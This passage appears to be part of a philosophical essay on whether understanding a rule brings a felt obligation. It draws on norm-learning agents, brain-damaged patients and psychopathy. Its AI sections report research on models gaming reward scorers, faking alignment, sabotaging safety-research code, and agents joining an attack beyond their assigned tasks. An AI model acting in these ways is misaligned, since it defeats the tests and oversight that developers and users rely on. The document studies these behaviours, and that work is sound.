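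### Agents that infer rules

An artificial agent can learn a rule without anyone rewarding or punishing it for the acts the rule covers. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, put a newcomer among three experienced agents that gathered apples beside a river and followed five rules. One rule forbade taking apples from another agent's territory, and another required cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30 per cent dirty. The newcomer started with 68 possible rules and assigned each a low probability.

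The newcomer assumed that the others wanted apples and that they all followed the same rules. Suppose it sees an agent walk past an apple on someone else's land. To use invented figures, the agent might ignore the apple one time in five if no rule forbids taking it, and nine times in ten if a rule does. The observation is then 4.5 times as likely if the rule exists. A newcomer that initially gave the rule a 5 per cent probability would raise it to 19 per cent after one such observation, 52 per cent after two and 96 per cent after four. Three-year-olds seem to make an even bolder inference when they correct a puppet after seeing an adult act once.

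The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 time steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error from sanctions can need millions. It was never confident that farmers had to pay their cleaners, because a farmer had to chase its cleaner to pay it and often failed, so it looked as if farmers had no such duty. Only about a third of the rules that the newcomer accepted by the end were among the five, and the rest did not exist. For example, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55 per cent dirty, but the others had never done so only because they kept the river cleaner than that.

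All this concerns how the agent finds out what the rules are. Its motive to obey comes from a separate part of the design:

total reward = ordinary reward − (probability that the rule exists × cost of breaking it)

If an apple is worth 1 and breaking the rule subtracts 10, an agent that gives the rule a probability of 5 per cent expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from taking the apple, and takes it. At 96 per cent it expects 1 − 9.6 = −8.6, and leaves it. (In the experiments, the newcomer used a simpler method and obeyed any rule whose probability passed a threshold.) The agent has only watched others in the meantime, so its restraint doesn't come from its own past punishments, unlike that of the dog that stopped eating meat.

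But the newcomer still follows a rule because it counts a violation as a loss, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan set the size of that loss. If they had set it to zero, the newcomer would have learned the same rules and ignored them. If an apple were worth 20, the newcomer would take it despite being sure of the rule, just as the agent with the red square accepts a loss of five points when the way round is too long. The two researchers acknowledge this, and remark that designers can often give machines a motive to comply. They also suggest that a real punishment would be both evidence that a norm exists, as it is for Sripada and Stich, and a motive to comply.

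A penalty for breaking rules can also teach an agent to get round them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, discusses designs in which a separate component judges whether an act complies with the relevant norms, and the agent learns from that judgment along with its other rewards. He calls one resulting problem norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms. For example, a delivery robot that may use a hospital's emergency lift only when carrying blood could learn to keep a bag of blood on board all day. It would comply with the rule as written, but anyone who understood why the rule existed would see that it was cheating.

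### Training language models on rules and reasons

Language models can learn from the text of a rule or from rewards for obeying it, so developers can compare the two. In December 2024, OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment. Until then, its models had mostly had to infer the company's safety rules from examples and scores. OpenAI gave a model the written rules and collected answers in which its reasoning referred to them. It then trained a model to produce such answers without being shown the rules. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning, using scores from another model that was given the rules. OpenAI reported that the resulting models refused harmful requests more reliably and harmless ones less often. They also did well on encoded requests and requests in languages other than English, which the example answers had not covered.

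The method combined the text of the rules with rewards for following them, so those results don't isolate the effect of the text. A study by Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic in early 2025 came closer. They trained models on invented documents about whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to cheat to obtain rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, and nobody rewarded the models for cheating. Models trained on documents describing Claude as prone to cheating became more inclined to seek reward by improper means, while those trained on documents describing the opposite did not. Description alone can evidently change a model's behavior for better or worse.

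Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more weight to reasons. It explains why the company wants Claude to behave in certain ways, and Anthropic uses it in training. One of its examples is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic. Anthropic feared that if Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might learn the broader lesson that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. This was a prediction, not an experimental result, and it assumes that a model generalises from what its conduct seems to mean.

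*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) tested an assumption of this kind. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program stop early and report that it had passed its tests. They then trained it with rewards on real tasks where such tricks worked, and it learned to use them. It also began to misbehave in ways no one had rewarded. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning showed it pretending to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for safety research, including a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

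The researchers then repeated the training with a short added instruction that presented cheating as acceptable in these tasks. The tricks earned the same rewards as before, and the model used them in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, so rewarding it for forbidden cheating makes the other kinds more likely too. On this view, permission breaks the association, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make a person more likely to lie to her friends.

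Of these experiments, this one comes closest to holding the reward fixed and changing only what the conduct means. It is strong evidence against the idea that the same rewards always teach the same thing. Like Lepper's children, who cheated less after obeying a mild threat, the learner seems to have drawn a wider lesson from how its conduct looked.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to cheat when its instructions permit cheating, and later behaved well because the tests did not include that permission. If so, the bad tendencies may still be there, tied to a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related danger, that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Researchers could learn more by replacing the permission with an irrelevant sentence that appears just as consistently. If that sentence worked equally well,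 the effect would not depend on what the permission means.

Even if the meaning did matter, the model may not have felt bound by a rule against cheating. The model that had no permission to cheat apparently grouped cheating with sabotage and deceit, which suggests some grasp of what kind of act it was, but it still cheated whenever cheating was rewarded.

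## Knowing a rule without feeling bound by it

A language model that groups cheating with sabotage and deceit but still cheats seems to have some grasp of the rule it breaks. Similarly, a man who parks across a wheelchair ramp may know the rule against it and agree that it is a good one, yet feel nothing when he breaks it. If he really understands the rule, understanding is not enough for a sense of obligation.

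### Whether an "ought" must move anyone

Philosophers called internalists deny that the man can sincerely judge that he ought to move his car and have no motive at all to move it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), they hold that a sincere moral judgment necessarily brings some motivation, though stronger desires, depression or weakness of will may defeat it. Kant's claim that recognising the moral law produces respect is a related view. Externalists think moral judgments usually motivate people but need not. Most of them say that a judgment moves a person when she also has a suitable desire, such as a wish to do what is right, and that most people have such a desire.

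Michael Smith, a leading internalist, argued that when people change their moral judgments, we expect their motivation to change too. If a friend convinces a woman that eating meat is wrong, we expect her to feel at least some reluctance about her next steak. On Smith's view, the reluctance comes with the judgment. He thought an externalist would have to say that the woman wanted all along to do whatever is right, and has now learned that this includes avoiding meat. Smith found such a person odd, since she would care about animals only because caring about them was right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied that a wish to be moral can lead someone to care about something and then value it for its own sake. This is plausible, so externalists can explain the woman's reluctance too.

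Externalists also point to the amoralist, an imaginary person who makes moral judgments but does not care about them. Internalists usually answer that he doesn't mean what he says. The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that such people use "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what others call wrong. An unrepentant burglar might do this when he tells a judge that he knows he did wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case. A woman has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thought she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and no longer feels moved to help, but she still thinks she ought to. She isn't pretending or depressed, and she obviously knows what "ought" means. Her case is a problem for internalists, who hold that moral judgment is necessarily connected to motivation. Some of them now claim only that a judgment must either motivate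 or be suitably connected to other judgments that do, and her earlier judgments meet this condition. That is a large concession if the question is what she feels, because it allows her to judge today that she ought to help without feeling moved to.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as understanding. A person could think it right to keep a promise without thinking that this gives her a reason to keep it. She would know what the norm requires but not grasp it as binding. So the amoralist shows that knowing a norm is not enough, which few people would deny. To show that grasping it as binding isn't enough either, one would need an example of someone who treats the norm as a reason and is still unmoved. The woman who has stopped helping may be such an example, if she thinks she still has a reason to help.

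Ordinary usage seems to favour the internalists. In an experiment that the philosopher Jesse Prinz cites, people read about two marijuana smokers. One said smoking it was wrong, but felt no guilt and didn't object to others smoking it. The other said it was not wrong, but felt guilty and disapproved of other smokers. Most people thought only the second smoker really considered it wrong. But this is evidence of how people use the words, and they could be using them to describe two different states.

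### Patients who judge well and act badly

Some neurological patients may be real amoralists. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described EVR, an accountant who had an operation at 35 on a tumour in his ventromedial (VM) prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. After the operation he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, could not keep a job and divorced twice. He still did very well on intelligence tests, and in a later study he reasoned normally about social problems and moral dilemmas.

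In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) argues that internalists face a dilemma over such patients. If they say only that moral judgments motivate people who are practically rational, and being practically rational means wanting to do what one judges best, their claim is true by definition. If they say that moral judgments motivate everyone who makes them, the patients are counterexamples. The patients use moral words correctly and give much the same answers as other people, yet fail to act accordingly. Emotionally charged pictures make most people sweat slightly, so their skin conducts electricity better. The patients lack this response, which Roskies takes as evidence that they lack motivation.

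Michael Cholbi suggested that the patients can reason about morality without holding moral beliefs, much as someone can work out what would follow if the moon were made of cheese. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, Roskies (2006) replies that such reasoning could not produce the patients' answers. A patient who accepted only that *if* enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them, could not say whether selling people is wrong without also taking a view about slavery. Roskies compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed to form new memories, who still remember events from before the injury. She thinks that people need the VM cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them, and that the region connects moral beliefs to the systems that produce emotion and action. If an injury can cut this connection, a person can hold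 a moral belief without being motivated to act on it.

Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues in reply that the evidence does not show that the patients completely lack motivation. In her view, when they are actually deciding, they form weaker judgments than other people about what they ought to do. Their motivation is therefore also weaker, and it is outweighed by their desires for bigger and quicker rewards. EVR, for example, might have thought he had only a weak reason not to risk his savings.

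Leary is probably right that Roskies's evidence does not establish a total lack of motivation. Skin conductance measures arousal, and someone can intend to return a library book without a rise in skin conductance. People injured as adults are also not usually violent. Their judgments may still restrain them, or old habits could explain this. Their judgments are not entirely normal, however. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* that patients judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than other people did.

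But Leary's reply works only if we can measure a judgment's strength independently of how much it motivates the patient. Otherwise an internalist could explain any lack of motivation by saying that the judgment was weak. The patients' problems also extend beyond obligation. EVR's business venture mainly hurt him and his family, and it may have been a failure of prudence as much as of conscience. The injury could weaken the effect of all of a person's judgments about what to do, including moral ones.

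### Psychopathy and the sorting of wrongs

An internalist can appeal to the ordinary moral motives that patients like EVR had before their injuries. This is harder with people with psychopathy, who may never have had such motives. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation, impulsive behaviour and a lack of guilt and empathy. If people with the disorder understand moral rules as well as anyone, they are strong evidence that someone can understand a rule without feeling bound by it.

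James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths seemed not to understand moral rules. He gave Turiel's test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all patients in secure psychiatric hospitals in England. The test asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. The other offenders distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting, from conventional ones, such as talking in class, much as young children do. The psychopaths did not, and they were less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was wrong.

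Blair had expected the psychopaths to say that permission could make hitting acceptable, as it can with talking in class. Instead they tended to say that both would be wrong even with permission. *Psychopaths and blame* presents the common explanation that people who don't empathise with a victim fail to see suffering as a reason that no authority can remove. That would explain why the psychopaths treated hitting and talking in class alike, but not why they were so strict about talking. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules because they hoped to leave the hospital. If so, their answers are weak evidence of what they understood.

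In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to prevent this sort of posing. They gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a list of acts and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. The prisoners had to decide which ones, so they could not look good by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, but scores on some components of psychopathy did, as did intelligence. Aharoni and his colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

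This is better evidence than Blair's, because the sample was larger and the format left less room for posing. But a prisoner could have sorted the acts correctly just by knowing what other people think, so the result doesn't show that he thought hitting was wrong himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own standards from their knowledge of society's by asking American online workers either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. It suggests that people high in psychopathy differ in both. But *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a difference only in what people would choose to do. Many people with psychopathic traits probably know the rules well enough to report them, but it remains uncertain how many accept them.

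### A weak response to punishment

Psychopathy also seems to affect learning from punishment. In a 1957 experiment by David Lykken, people had to learn a long sequence of correct levers, and some of the wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic prisoners learned the sequence about as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the shocks. In 1970 F. J. Schmauk used a similar task with different punishments. Psychopathic participants did poorly when the punishment was a shock or the experimenter's disapproval, but they avoided losing money as well as anyone. So they can learn from some punishments, but disapproval, which parents use most, is among those that affect them least.

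Under the learning rule that explained the dog and the meat, punishment can have a weak effect either because the learner corrects too little of each error or because it registers the punishment as mild. The dog corrected half of each error and gave up the meat after two scoldings. If it had corrected only a twentieth, it would have needed 18. If it had corrected half but registered each scolding as −0.2 instead of −1, the learned penalty would never have exceeded 0.2, too little to outweigh meat worth 0.6. Schmauk's result looks more like the second case, since a slow learner should also have been slow to avoid losing money.

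If a child hits someone and finds the victim's crying upsetting, the crying is also a kind of punishment. According to *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, one prominent theory holds that emotional deficits keep people with psychopathic traits from learning to avoid acts that distress others. The theory connects the missing guilt with the odd moral reasoning that Blair reported. A child who feels nothing when her brother cries does not learn to dread hitting him, and she may also miss the most obvious reason for the rule. However, several studies do not support the theory, as they found that psychopathic people judge harm in moral dilemmas much as others do.

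### Brain damage in infancy

If an emotional response to punishment helps children understand moral rules, brain damage that blunts this response should impair moral understanding more when it occurs in infancy than in adulthood. Steven Anderson and four colleagues reported evidence of this in 1999, but from only two people. One was a woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the other was a man who had an operation on a brain tumour at three months. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, normal intelligence and stable, educated families. As they grew up, both stole, lied and showed little remorse, and punishment did not improve their behaviour.

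Unlike patients injured as adults, these two also reasoned poorly about moral dilemmas, treating them mostly as a matter of avoiding punishment. This fits Roskies's view that people need the region to acquire moral concepts, and she cites the study in support. EVR had 35 years to learn about promises and fairness before his brain was damaged, while the woman had barely begun to talk when hers was.

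The two cases pose a problem for the view that obligation is only fear of punishment. Both patients could give punishment as a reason against an act, but neither showed the usual bodily signs of arousal before a risky choice in a gambling task. So a person can know that an act may be punished, or that a rule forbids it, and still not be held back. A theory that bases obligation on fear therefore has to include felt dread, not only the knowledge that punishment is likely.

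Two people's cases are weak evidence that children *need* to learn from punishment in order to understand morality. The damage could have impaired learning from punishment and moral reasoning separately. Their conduct may also have deprived them of the friendships in which other children learn what people expect of one another. Tests of moral reasoning measure what people say about a dilemma, so someone who finds the topic boring may score badly despite understanding it.

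### Language models that disown what they did

Language models are a more recent example of learners that don't always act on what they can say. METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models had exploited flaws in the programs that scored their work. One model, which was supposed to make a program run faster, instead found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the speed measurement. When METR asked, models that had done this sort of thing could say that it was not what the user wanted. Similarly, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

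It is simpler to say that training gave such a model two behaviours with little connection between them than to call it an amoralist. The model learned to describe what users want by training on human writing and being rewarded for good answers to questions. It learned to get high scores because it was rewarded for them, including some that it earned by exploiting a flaw. Nothing in the training guaranteed that the model would act on its description of what users want.

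A model's statements after the event are weak evidence against this simpler description, because the question may have prompted the answer. Reasoning before the act is better evidence, since it at least makes the relevant information available while the model is choosing. For a stronger test, researchers could change only whether the user objects to the shortcut. If the model used it less often when the user objected, its conduct would depend to some extent on what it can report. Instructions and other measures applied when a model is in use reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it, so the two behaviours probably aren't completely separate.

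Even a close connection would not be a sense of obligation, because a system could use what it knows about a user's wishes without any idea of being bound by them. These cases therefore show that a system can describe a demand correctly and still act against it, but not that it understood an obligation and felt nothing.

The human cases are similar in one respect. On Roskies's account, different systems in EVR's brain also produced his judgments and his conduct, and the injury disconnected them. But before the injury he had spent decades keeping promises and feeling bad about broken ones, so there is much more reason to think that he understood the judgments he made.

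### Building motive and understanding together

The human cases make it likely that people can understand a rule without feeling bound by it, at least when understanding means being able to say what the rule requires and why. But neither EVR's later life nor Aharoni's study of prisoners is evidence that people can feel obliged without any idea of a norm, so understanding may still be necessary. A defender of the constitutive claim can accept all of this and add that a sense of obligation requires a motive as well as a grasp of the norm.

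Punishment could help a child both understand a rule and feel bound by it. Suppose a boy pushes his sister off a swing, she cries, and their father tells him that she was there first. If her crying and his father's displeasure upset him, he acquires some dread of pushing her. Being upset may also make him listen to his father, and so notice that the swing was hers to use. A boy who is not upset gets the same explanation but has less reason to listen. On this account, punishment teaches him about the rule partly by making it matter to him.

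Aharoni's results limit how strong this claim can be. If people who respond weakly to punishment can still sort wrongs about as well as others, they must have learned to do so another way, perhaps from explanations alone. Children who learn in the ordinary way may gain a motive and an understanding that support each other, while a child who learns mainly from explanations may end up knowing the rules without feeling bound by them.

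Rewards may partly compensate for the weakness. In 2005 David Hawes and Mark Dadds studied a programme that taught parents to manage the behaviour of boys aged four to eight with conduct problems. Callous and unemotional boys responded less well than the others to time-outs, a mild punishment in which a parent briefly removes the child from whatever he is doing. They responded about as well as the others to praise and rewards for good behaviour. But a boy who shares his toys for praise may still not feel obliged to share them.
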